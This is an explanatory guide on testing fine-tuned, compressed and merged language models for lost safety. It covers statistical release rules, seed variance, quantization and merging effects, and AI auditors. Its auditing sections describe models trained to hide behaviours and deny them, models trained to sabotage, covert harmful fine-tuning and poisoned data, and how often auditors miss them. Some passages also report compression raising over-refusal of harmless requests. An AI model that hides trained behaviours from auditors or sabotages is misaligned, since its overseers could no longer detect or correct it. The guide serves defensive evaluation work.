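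These calculations treat the prompts as a random sample from a larger population of requests. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that without this assumption, the gap on those prompts is a fixed number and there is nothing to test. Public benchmarks aren't random samples of what an insurer's customers ask, so the bound applies only to requests like those in the benchmark. The prompts also have to be independent. If the 500 prompts are 100 requests in five wordings each, the formula overstates the certainty of the result, and the insurer needs a method for clustered data, such as the one in *Beyond Point Estimates*.

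### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A modifier might analyse the same 500 prompts with a more familiar test, the exact McNemar test, which assumes that the two models are equally safe. Under that assumption, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 on the 26 prompts where the models differ would occur 7.6% of the time, which is above the usual limit of 5%. The modifier could truthfully report "no significant difference", although the data are compatible with a loss of 3.7 points.

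A smaller test makes a "not significant" result more likely. Suppose that, out of 100 prompts, seven fail only in the derivative and two fail only in the parent. The observed loss is 5 points and its upper bound is almost 10, yet the McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.18, so the difference is "not significant". With only 20 prompts, a tester would rarely find a significant loss.

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) calculates how often different release rules would release a bad model. In one example, the new model is 20 points worse than the old one, the acceptable loss is 5 points, and the standard error is 10. A rule that releases the model unless a test detects an unacceptable loss would release it 56% of the time. A rule that requires the model to pass a non-inferiority test would release it less than 0.1% of the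 time.

They also simulated a model tested on 32 categories of task, whose loss in one category was slightly more than the acceptable limit. The model passed the rule based on detecting harm in 99.7% of trials and the non-inferiority test in 2.6%. The first figure is so high partly because testers who check many categories usually demand stronger evidence in each one to avoid false alarms, which makes harm harder to detect. A non-inferiority test that a model must pass in every category needs no such adjustment, but each added requirement makes it harder for a good model to pass. A model with a 90% chance of passing each of the four tests in this section has only a 66% chance of passing them all, if the results are independent.

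Even the right test becomes less reliable with repeated attempts. Zhang, Wu and Qian simulated testing 100 candidate models, all slightly too harmful, and releasing any that passed. At least one was released in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% error limit by the number of candidates reduced this rate to 3.0%. A modifier with many versions should choose one using a separate set of prompts, then test it once on new prompts. If it fails and the modifier repairs it, the repaired version should also be tested on new prompts.

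Strict testing can also block improvements. Zhang, Wu and Qian tested updates to small image classifiers with only 35 to 37 examples per category and an acceptable loss of 3 points. Every update failed, including some with higher average accuracy than the old model. They haven't tried their procedure on language models. Strict testing is still safer, because a tester with too little data keeps the old model instead of releasing one that might be worse.

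### Who should set the margin

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines a margin as the largest difference that does not matter in practice, fixed before anyone sees the data, and notes that the US Food and Drug Administration requires the same in trials of new treatments. It recommends a smaller margin where a wrong action is much worse than a human review. Only the deployer knows how the two compare. The modifier shouldn't choose the margin, because a wide one makes its model easier to sell. Nobody should choose it after seeing the results, because a margin of 3.7 points can then seem reasonable even if it wouldn't have before.

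The size of the margin also needs a justification. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) used a 3-point margin to compare compressed programming models on 542 tasks. It chose this margin because every step up to a larger model gained at least 5.2 points, more than any loss the margin allowed. It also reported that its conclusions held for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points, so readers can see how sensitive they are to the choice.

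For harmful answers, the insurer has to consider the consequences, so that reasoning doesn't apply. If the parent fails on 4% of harmful prompts, a 3-point margin allows the fine-tuned model to fail on almost 7%, or nearly three-quarters more. If customers send 200 such requests a year and they resemble the test prompts, the insurer would be accepting up to six more harmful answers a year. That may be tolerable if staff check every draft, but too many if customers see the answers directly.

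The right margin depends on the kind of failure. The insurer might accept a 3-point increase in refusals of harmless questions, which mostly cause annoyance, but only a 1-point increase in help with fraud. A margin of zero would require evidence that the derivative is safer than its parent, so an unchanged model would nearly always fail. For the most serious requests, it makes more sense for people to read every answer and for the insurer to reject the model if any answer is dangerous.

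The insurer's decision is easier with the invented model card. The parent answered 6 of 400 harmful requests and the derivative answered 19, a loss of 3.25 points. This exceeds a 3-point margin, so the insurer can fail the model without calculating an upper bound.

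## Does a passed check still hold after retraining or conversion?

A test covers one set of weights, and the insurer may not use those weights for long. The software firm might retrain its model every quarter as new letters arrive. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service repeats the same procedure for every customer. The insurer's own engineers might compress the model to fit a cheaper server or merge it with another. Each of these steps produces a new, untested model.

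### Running the same recipe again

A recipe is everything that determines a training run except the random seed: the parent model, data, method, settings and software. The seed is a number that initializes the training software's random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two runs of the same recipe with different seeds produce different weights.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, by researchers at Canada's National Research Council, measured how much fine-tuning affects safety. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and Alpaca, using 14,624 examples from each dataset. They trained each combination of model and dataset with five random seeds and saved the weights after each of five passes over the data, which gave 100 checkpoints. Another 50 came from training Llama on its own answers. A judge model counted how many of 440 harmful requests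 each checkpoint fulfilled.

Llama models trained on Dolly for four passes varied the most, fulfilling 73% to 82% of the requests depending on the seed. That spread is three times the insurer's 3-point margin, so one run of a recipe could pass the insurer's test and the next could fail it. Part of the spread comes from sampling, because these models ran at a temperature of 0.7. But scores also differed at temperature zero, where only the training seed could cause the difference.

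Training for more passes either increased the share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled or left it at an already raised level. The Llama models did worse on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, but temperature made no clear difference to the Mistral models. Even for Llama, the ranges of results at the two temperatures overlapped so much that someone who had trained only one model might have concluded the opposite.

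The Llama models trained on their own answers fulfilled far fewer harmful requests than those trained on answers written by people. This suggests that new content in the training data causes most of the loss of safety, which matters to a firm that retrains on new letters every quarter. The researchers describe both parent models as instruction-tuned, but link to versions without instruction training. This makes it less certain how much safety the fine-tuning removed, but matters little for the spread between runs.

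### How often does a recipe fail?

A publisher could run its recipe many times and report how many runs went wrong. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, looked for such reports among the 5,000 most-downloaded fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face. They examined the top 100 and a random 200 of the rest, four of which had no card. In the random group, 65% of the cards listed the training settings and 56% gave the seed, usually the software's default of 42. Only three cards in either group reported results from more than one run, and none stated how often training failed. Two disclosed that the published model was the best of several seeds.

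To find out what such cards leave out, Choi and colleagues trained models to detect hallucinated answers to questions. They combined nine parent models with four training set sizes and ran each of the 36 recipes 59 times, for 2,124 runs. A run failed if its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true and on hallucinated answers) was below 0.70. Guessing would score 0.50.

One recipe, based on the model RoBERTa-large, had a mean score of 0.884. Most of its 59 runs scored about 0.97, but 12 failed, several with scores close to chance. Of the 27 recipes with a mean above 0.70, 15 failed in more than 10% of their runs. A recipe with a reassuring mean can therefore still have a substantial chance of producing a useless model in a new run.

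The number that matters to someone who reruns a recipe is its failure probability, p, the chance that a new run misses the required score. Suppose n independent runs all succeed. The largest failure probability compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, follows in three steps:

- Chance that all n runs succeed: (1 − p)ⁿ
- Set this chance to 5%: (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- Solve for p: upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

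| Runs, all successful | Upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 22 | 13% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Five clean runs are weak evidence, because a recipe that fails 45% of the time would still produce five clean runs in a row about one time in 20. It takes 59 clean runs to bring the upper bound on the failure rate below 5% at 95% confidence.

Choi and colleagues propose that whoever runs the training should add a "recipe card" to the model card. It would name the recipe, the test data and the score that a run must reach. It would also state the highest acceptable failure rate, the confidence level and the number of runs, all fixed before the first run. The card would record who chose these values and who accepted them for deployment. After the runs, the card's author would add the number of failures, including discarded runs, and an upper bound on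 the failure rate. The claim would be marked "established" if this bound is no higher than the highest acceptable rate, and "not established" if it is higher.

The sample cards use 90% confidence and accept a failure rate of up to 10%, so a recipe needs at least 22 runs to pass, even with no failures. One recipe failed in 3 of 59 runs, or 5%, but the upper confidence bound was 11%, so its card reads "not established". The recipe may still meet the 10% limit, because a recipe that really fails 5% of the time has only a 43% chance of passing with 59 runs and needs 128 runs for an 80% chance.

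A check's result applies only to the training recipe that was tested, including its data and settings. The procedure for BERT-base, an older and much smaller model, did not fail in any of 59 runs on the original questions, but it failed in 20 of 29 runs on data from conversations. Mistral-7B failed in 21% of runs under one set of settings, but it failed in only 2% with a lower learning rate and longer training.

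The experiments measured accuracy at spotting hallucinations, not whether models refuse harmful requests, so using recipe cards for safety extends the idea beyond what was tested. The insurer could count a run as failed if the model helped with more than 8% of harmful requests, and the same formula would apply. But the measured failure rates won't apply to safety, which also takes more work to measure. For Qwen3-14B, the largest model in the study, 59 short runs and their automatic scoring took about 2.6 hours on a graphics processor. Giving 59 insurance models 500 harmful prompts each would produce 29,500 answers. At the 8.2% flag rate in the earlier judge example, people would have to read about 2,400 of them.

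For most deployers, testing each new model before using it makes more sense. OpenAI seems to do something similar for its fine-tuning customers. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reproduces a log in which the company spent 13 minutes evaluating a new GPT-4o-mini model against its usage policies before enabling it. Recipe cards are more useful when choosing between suppliers, or when a service retrains models automatically and may not check each one. Their main weakness is that the author benefits from a good result, and outsiders can't confirm that the author counted every run. Choi and colleagues suggest that an auditor with access to the training data could rerun the recipe a few times.

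### Compression

Compression needs no training data, and anyone can do it with a single command, so the person who compresses a model is often not the one who tested it. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examines the common shortcut of checking that a compressed model still writes well and assuming that it is still safe. In ten of the 51 combinations studied, which covered six models and several formats, text quality improved or fell by no more than about 2 points, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 points. The worst case was a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-1B whose quality score rose by 8.5 points.

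The number of bits didn't predict the damage. The table gives the largest change in refusal rate that a judge model found in each format.

| Format | Bits per weight, roughly | Models tested | Largest change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8 | 4 | 2.6 |
| Q4_K_M | 4 to 5 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 3 | 6 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 2 to 3 | 6 | 16.4 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 6 | 51.4 |
| AWQ | 4 | 5 | 56.8 |

The format's name isn't a reliable guide either. In Kadadekar's tests, AWQ and GPTQ lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3.2-3B by 23 and 21 points. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compressed the same model with different software and tested it on different requests. The AWQ copy showed no significant change, and the GPTQ copy complied about 5 points less often than the original. With the software's default 4-bit format, Llama-3.2-3B complied with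 34.8% of disguised harmful requests, down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't simply become safer. In a different test, Kaya began Qwen2.5-3B's answer with the first few words of a compliant reply. The compressed copy went on to give harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. A third model showed no significant change.

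To find the cause, Kaya changed the original weights by the same amount as the rounding had, but in random patterns. On average, these changes had almost no effect on refusals. Reversing the real rounding errors tended to reverse the effect, and doubling them made it larger. The outcome depends on how each weight was rounded, which would explain why two 4-bit copies of one model can behave differently. A version of Llama with only half the rounding error predicted text almost as well as the original, but complied with harmful requests 5.8 points less often. A deployer who checked only how well it predicted text would probably have missed the change.

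Over-refusal can also rise or fall. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), 4-bit compression increased refusals of harmless requests by 22.4 points in one small Qwen model and reduced them by 15.2 points in another. The average across the models rose by only half a point. No 8-bit copy changed significantly, and Kaya likewise recommends 8 bits where memory allows. The advice is sensible, but the evidence comes mostly from small models, and an 8-bit copy still needs testing.

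Engineers can also compress a model's KV cache, the intermediate results it stores as it reads a conversation. This doesn't change the weights, so a hash of the weights file won't reveal it. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) found that refusals on HarmBench hardly changed with an 8-bit cache. With a 3-bit cache, DeepSeek-7B's refusal rate fell from 52% to 33%, while Gemma-2-9B's fell by only about 1 point. At 2 bits, Gemma's rate fell from 73% to 13%.

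### Merging

How a merge affects refusals depends on both the parent model and what is merged into it. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, made 120 merged models from three instruct models and gave each one 400 harmful requests. Adding a harmless mathematics skill to Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B didn't make either model answer more of them. Mistral-7B already answered 48%, and adding either mathematics or an "uncensored" model raised that to between 51% and 65%. Adding the uncensored model to Qwen raised its rate from 20% to as much as 61%. Four ordinary merging methods gave almost the same results, although *LED-Merging* (2025) reports much lower rates for a method designed to protect refusals.

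Merging an instruct model with its pretrained version can also make it worse at avoiding toxic text. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested this with Gemma-3-12B. When the instruct model had 90% of the weight, the merged model scored 58.2 for avoiding toxic text, down from the instruct model's 86.4, although its ability to follow instructions fell by only 1 to 3 points. An insurer that deployed the merged model instead of the instruct model would therefore face a higher risk of toxic output. The paper argues that such merges add no new risk because the pretrained model is already public, but that argument applies at most to society as a whole.

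Merging two models can damage an ability that one of them had, even when both were trained for safety. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, merged a small model that refused disguised harmful requests with one that graded how harmful medical requests were. The merged models' grading accuracy fell from 77% to 13% or less, which is worse than guessing among the four grades, but they kept most of the refusals, so a refusal test alone would not have detected the problem.

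### A new version of the parent

When the laboratory releases an improved parent model, the software firm may be tempted to attach its old adapter, which it trained for the old weights and nobody has tested with the new ones. *ReLoRA* (2026) found that reused adapters lost some of their task performance on updated parents but still did better than no adapter. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) found that adding the weight changes from one version of a model to another often worked about as well as fine-tuning the new version. Both results concern task performance, which a model can keep while losing many of its refusals, as the clinical assistant in the SafeTune experiments did.

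Clearer evidence shows that an update can disrupt a safety filter. Some filters are small classifiers that score a request using the model's internal activations and flag it when the score passes a threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless requests, then replaced the underlying model. The share of harmless requests flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, reaching 15% in the largest rise, and fell by at least half in one. The filter still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost as well as before, so the usual accuracy measure did not reveal the problem. Resetting the threshold using stored harmless requests corrected the false-alarm rate in all nine comparisons in the study's first phase.

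### Changes that should trigger a new test

The insurer should decide in advance which changes require a new test. There is a precedent in medicine. Choi and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for retraining a medical device together with the criteria each new version must meet. The insurer should compare each new version with both the version it replaces and the original parent model.

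| Change | Why the old result may no longer apply |
|---|---|
| New training run, same recipe | A different seed produces different weights and can move the safety score by several points |
| New or edited training data | New content can weaken refusals even if it is harmless |
| Different training settings or length | The same data can produce a different failure rate |
| Compressed weights, or a new format or conversion tool | The effect depends on the exact rounding, which differs between copies |
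| Compressed cache | Refusals can disappear although the weights file is unchanged |
| Merge with any other model | The result can lose behaviour that each of its parents had |
| New parent version under an old adapter | Nobody trained or tested the two together |
| New model under an existing safety filter | The old threshold may block harmless requests or let harmful ones through |
| New prompt template, system prompt or temperature | The earlier test measured behaviour under different conditions |
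| Weights file with an unexplained new hash | The file is no longer the one that the insurer tested |

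## What do benchmark comparisons miss, and what else can be inspected?

Even retesting after every change covers only the conditions the tester tried. A fine-tuned model can match its parent on every benchmark and still behave badly when a conversation turns to a certain subject or when the user seems to belong to a certain group. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) studied a model that mentioned whales in 94% of its answers under one condition and almost never otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the condition would have found nothing odd.

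Suppose the insurance model gives dangerous advice in one kind of conversation, and 1 in 10,000 of its conversations will be of that kind. If the insurer tests 500 prompts drawn at random from real conversations, the chance of including at least one of that kind is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 30,000 prompts. A public benchmark may contain no such prompts, in which case a longer benchmark of the same type wouldn't help.

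Benchmarks are good at detecting the ordinary loss of refusals that harmless fine-tuning can cause, because it shows up across many requests. To find behaviour that depends on an unknown condition, an inspector needs clues about where to look, which can come from the training data, the weights and the model's internal activity.

### An AI auditor that reads the training data

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) considered companies that let customers fine-tune a model through an online service. These companies have the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned one. The researchers gave all three to an AI auditor, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which investigated for about 20 steps and then rated the fine-tuned model's risk from 0 to 10.

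The auditor was tested on eight harmful fine-tunes and five harmless ones. It examined each model 20 times with each set of tools, which gave 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones per set. The harmful models were difficult cases that a filter reading the training examples one at a time had missed, and several looked fairly safe when asked harmful questions directly. The harmless ones included models trained on Alpaca, on texts about proteins and disease, and on Kashmiri, a language with little training data. The table shows the share of audits of harmful models that raised an alarm at different false alarm rates.

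| What the auditor could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard benchmark of 330 harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions and standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, questions and a benchmark it could adapt | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
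| The same, plus summaries of all the data | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The training data helped the auditor decide what to test. After reading some examples, the auditor could rewrite the benchmark's requests to resemble them and see whether the fine-tuned model answered differently from its parent.

At the 1% false-alarm rate, adding tools did not always improve detection. Adding summaries of the data lowered it from 47.7% to 4.2%, and adding the ability to run code raised it to 56.2%. These swings are weak evidence about the tools, because 1% of 100 harmless audits is a single audit. With all the tools, one harmless audit scored 9. Excluding it required a threshold of 10, which only 6.2% of the harmful audits reached. In the 5% column, where one odd result matters less, the last four rows are almost equal.

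The auditor also struggled with fine-tunes that were meant to be harmless but had become slightly less safe. The Kashmiri model occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers weren't very coherent or useful. Egler and colleagues counted a high score for that model as a false alarm because nobody had meant any harm. That is right for a company deciding whether a customer is malicious, but a deployer would want to know about the failures to refuse whatever the customer intended.

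### What an alarm is worth

If harmful models are rare, most alarms will be false even with a 1% false-alarm rate. Nobody knows how rare they are, but suppose 1 fine-tune in 1,000 is harmful and the auditor examines 100,000 of them with its best set of tools.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 56 | 999 | 1,055 |
| No alarm | 44 | 98,901 | 98,945 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

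Only 56 of the 1,055 alarms are correct, so an alarm raises the probability that a model is harmful from 0.1% to about 5%. That is enough to justify examining the model more closely, but not enough to conclude that it is harmful. Without an alarm, the probability falls only to about 0.044%, because the auditor misses almost half of the harmful models.

The share of correct alarms could be even lower, because one false alarm in 100 audits is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 5.4%. At that rate, only 1% of the alarms would be correct. Even that range is too narrow, because the 100 audits covered only five models.

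The share of alarms that are correct depends just as much on which models the auditor examines. If an insurer audits only models from unknown uploaders with empty model cards, and 1 in 100 of those is harmful, 36% of its alarms will be correct.

A reviewer should look for different evidence instead of running the same auditor again, since a second run would probably misjudge the same models. If the review had the same error rates as the auditor but made unrelated mistakes, it would confirm about 32 of the 56 correct alarms and only 10 of the 999 false ones, so 76% of the confirmed alarms would be right. If the company treated unconfirmed alarms as clean results, it would clear the other 24 harmful models.

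Cost is a smaller obstacle, since an audit using only the data and questions cost about $1, compared with $120 for the average fine-tune in the experiment. Running ten such audits and having another agent review them and investigate further caught 49.4% of the harmful cases with no false alarms, up from 5.6% for a single audit. But no false alarms in 100 audits would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 3%.

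### Later auditors

A small test at Anthropic had a better result. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) reported that a person working with an AI auditor identified three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But the sabotaging models had not learned to conceal their sabotage, and two harmless models are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

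*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and are trained not to admit to it. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, didn't see the training data. It was allowed ten guesses per run, and one correct guess counted as success. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used another model to generate many varied texts for the audited model to continue.

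Extra tools also sometimes made this auditor worse. When it could read a collection of ready-made test conversations, its success rate fell to 30.9%, because it pursued the themes in those conversations and explored less on its own. Tools that examined the model's internal activity also did worse than the best prompt-only tools.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to make fine-tuned models describe what they had learned. They made about 600 models with known behaviours from one parent model and trained a single adapter that caused those models to report their behaviours. When attached to a new model from the same parent, the adapter often produced a correct description of behaviour that was absent from its training. An auditor using it succeeded on 59% of AuditBench runs, barely more than the 58.0% that Sheshadri and colleagues report for their best tool.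 On nine models with covert harmful training, similar to some in the 2025 experiment, the adapter produced a correct description 57.8% of the time. It also caused models that weren't hiding any abilities to report that they were in 15.8% of answers.

These success rates can't replace the figures in the base-rate calculation. Every AuditBench model had something to find, so an auditor that suspected everything would not have been penalized. The auditors were also much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which would probably detect more. A new study would need many more than five harmless models to show whether false alarms had also become rarer.

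### Scoring the training data

Whoever holds the training data can also examine it before training. The danger and safety directions that Wang and colleagues used to track a model's weights also provide a way to score each example for its likely effect on refusals. The software calculates how training on that one example would change the weights, then measures how closely the change points in each direction:

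- Risk score = alignment with the danger direction − alignment with the safety direction, added up over all the adjusted weight matrices

The changes must first be scaled to the same length. Without that step, examples with short answers tended to get high scores whether or not they were risky.

To test the scores, the researchers ranked 5,000 harmless Dolly examples by risk, divided them into fifths and trained a separate model on each fifth. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered harmfully.

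| Parent model | Riskiest 1,000 | Second | Third | Fourth | Safest 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71 | 29 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80 | 57 | 37 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 45 | 15 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

These are large differences for data that a person would probably judge to be all harmless. With two versions of the danger direction and a second dataset, the failure rate fell steadily from the riskiest fifth to the safest in 10 of 12 comparisons. A much simpler method, which used an existing model to judge how safe each example looked, separated the riskiest and safest groups almost as well, with an average gap of 44 points compared with 50, but it often put the middle groups in the wrong order.

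The scores also carried over to other models, so a small model can do the scoring with less compute. When the researchers used scores from Qwen3-8B to divide the data for the 32-billion-parameter version, the failure rate was 29% for the riskiest fifth and 2% for the safest. The Qwen scores were less useful for Llama, where even the fifth rated safest led to a failure rate of 28%.

The software firm could score its 6,200 letters this way and read the riskiest ones first, but it shouldn't delete them automatically. The experiment compared models trained on separate fifths of the data, so it doesn't show how much safety the firm would gain by removing the riskiest fifth and keeping the rest, or whether the model would then write worse letters. The scores also depend on the starting weights used to calculate them. When these were poorly chosen, training on the "riskiest" fifth raised Qwen's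 failure rate to only 38%.

Training data can affect more than refusals. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether fine-tuning would increase any of 16 failures, including deception and flattery. Leading models asked to read the data and predict the outcome did no better than guessing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8% and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 51.0%, on a test where guessing scores 50%.

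A more structured forecaster reached 69.7%. It used one AI agent to search the dataset for patterns that might encourage bad behaviour, and a simple statistical model to combine the resulting ratings with how common each failure was in earlier fine-tuning runs and how often the parent model already showed it. When the researchers used the forecaster's signals to remove examples from a real training set, models trained on the remaining data usually did better on multiple-choice tests of their behaviour but improved little in open conversations. Chen and colleagues conclude that such forecasts aren't yet reliable enough for choosing training data.

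### Comparing weights and internal activity

An inspector without the training data can look for traces of it in the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, subtract the parent's weights from the derivative's and compare the difference with those of reference models. They make the references from the same parent by training some on harmful answers and others on refusals or ordinary tasks. The calculation finds the mixture that best fits the derivative:

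- Change in weights ≈ c × (average harmful change) + n × (average harmless change)
- Score = c ÷ (c + n)

A score near 1 suggests training on harmful answers. In one test, pairs of models were trained on the same harmful requests, one to answer them and the other to refuse. Given one model of each kind, the method scored the harmful one higher 98.8% of the time. It still worked well when only 5% of the training examples were harmful, and models with higher scores generally failed more often in separate tests of their behaviour.

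When models misbehaved only under a particular condition, the method ranked the harmful model higher just 23% of the time, which is worse than chance. Adding reference models of that type raised the figure to 72%. So the method detects the kinds of harmful training its reference models represent, and an inspector has to guess those kinds in advance. It may also miss refusals lost through training on harmless letters, which is the insurer's more likely problem.

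Other methods try to describe what fine-tuning changed without references. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the parent's and derivative's probabilities for each next token on ordinary text, and lists the tokens that fine-tuning made more likely. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the models' internal activity over the first few tokens of text unrelated to the fine-tuning. An inspector can translate the average difference into words, which may reveal the subject of the fine-tuning.

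Petrowitsch and colleagues compared these approaches with one that finds the main directions in which the weights changed and translates them into words. They tested five models with hidden behaviours and a variant of each, all made from the same small Qwen model. The best weight-based method listed a word related to the behaviour among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The other approaches depended on the behaviour leaving some trace on ordinary text, and no method worked on every model.

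The study compared methods and did not test whether an inspector would notice anything. The researchers knew which words to look for, while an inspector would see a list such as "whale", "the", "for" and "who" and have to decide whether it meant anything. For each model, the researchers also trained a control on the same prompts with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the controls, so they reflected the training prompts rather than a hidden behaviour. An inspector who compares a derivative only with its parent can't distinguish between these two causes.

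A language model can also read both models' answers and describe how they differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that this method revealed one model's tendency to give harmful advice but missed another model's tendency to assume that its user was a woman. A method based on internal activity also missed that tendency. Both methods reported real differences that were only side effects of the fine-tuning, such as how clearly the model structured its explanations.

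### What each inspection requires

An insurer that has downloaded a fine-tuned model rarely has more than the weights of that model and its parent. It can usually get the parent's weights if the model card names the right parent and the parent's publisher releases them.

| What to inspect | What the inspector needs | Can the insurer do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Access to both models | Yes |
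| Token probabilities | Probabilities from both models | Yes, for downloaded models |
| Internal activity | Both sets of weights and software to record the activity | Yes, with specialist staff |
| Change in weights, scored against references | Both sets of weights and reference models from the same parent | Only after training the references |
| The model's own description | Weights and an adapter made for that parent | For very few parents |
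| Risk of each training example | Training data, a model's weights and the computed changes | Not without the letters |
| Data and behaviour together, using an AI auditor | Training data and both models | Not without the letters |

Some methods need less access than others. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), which looks for a task with poisoned training data, can start with the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each position from both models. But the auditor has to supply a list of possible tasks, and the method assumes the poisoned one is on it. An insurer that rents a model may not even get those probabilities, because the provider decides what to reveal.

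The missing training data is the hardest gap to fill. The software firm may have promised the two insurers that supplied its letters that it wouldn't share them, and removing names doesn't necessarily make a letter anonymous. Without the letters, the insurer has only questions and a standard benchmark. In the 2025 experiment, questions alone caught 1.4% of the harmful cases at the 1% false-alarm rate, and a standard benchmark alone caught 19.4%.

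Even with both sets of weights, the insurer may not be able to isolate what fine-tuning changed. If the software firm compressed its model before publishing it, subtracting the parent's weights gives a mixture of fine-tuning and rounding errors. If the card names the wrong parent, the difference includes changes the firm never made. The insurer can avoid both problems by asking for the uncompressed model and the parent's exact version. It could also ask the firm to let an outside auditor read the letters in confidence and report only the findings.

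## Who decides whether a fine-tuned model ships, and what happens if it fails?

Someone has to use the evidence from tests and inspections to decide whether a model goes into use. If a company fine-tunes a model on the developer's platform, the developer makes part of that decision. A company that downloads the weights needs its own release gate, because nobody else will stop it from deploying a bad model.

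### Gates on hosted platforms

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes a safety test that the company runs on each model its customers fine-tune. The test covers 13 categories, including hate, violence, sensitive data, instructions for self-harm and advice on illegal acts. Each category has a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many examples fail in any category. Customers get a message naming the failed categories, which can help them decide what to change before retraining. The guide doesn't give the thresholds or the number of test prompts.

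According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, Microsoft also scans the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds anything above a set severity. After training, it simulates conversations with the model and looks for the same harms in the answers. Customers can't change the thresholds, and they pay nothing for a run that fails either check. Microsoft logs only whether the model is deployable, so customers can't use the log to see whether one version did better than another.

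That description names older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4), so details such as the charging rule may have changed. Microsoft was still running safety checks in April 2026. According to its fine-tuning guide at the time, a customer who pauses a training job gets a deployable model only after safety evaluations. By then customers could also fine-tune four open-weight models on the platform, including Qwen-32B. Customers couldn't pause training for these, and the older description doesn't mention them, so a customer who fine-tunes one shouldn't assume that Microsoft tests the result.

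For the insurer, a data check would add little, because the letters contain nothing harmful, and training on them can still weaken refusals. Neither company describes a comparison with the parent model or a test for over-refusal. A fine-tuned model could therefore lose many of its refusals and still pass, as long as its failure rate stayed below the threshold. OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations as well. Customers of other services, such as those from Amazon, Google or companies that tune open-weight models, should ask whether the provider tests the finished model, what the test covers and whether they can see the scores.

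### What an undisclosed test costs customers

In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 mini had failed the safety test. The training data, which consisted of questions about analysing data and plans for answering them, seemed harmless. The customer then repeated an earlier training run that had passed, using the same dataset, seed and settings, and the new model failed. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent the problem, and that customers might need to wait a day or two before retrying a rejected job.

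We can't tell from one report how often this happens, but it shows how little a customer can find out. The test or the threshold might have changed. The trained model might also have been different, since training with the same seed can occasionally give a different result. Even a sound model could fail by chance. If it had a 99% chance of passing each of the 13 categories, and the results were independent, it would fail at least one about 12% of the time. A customer who doesn't know any of this may spend days removing harmless examples from the training data.

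OpenAI has good reason to keep the test prompts private, because customers could train their models to pass them. But it could publish the thresholds, the number of prompts and a version number for the test without revealing much. The customer in the thread would then have known at once whether the test had changed.

### The end of OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning

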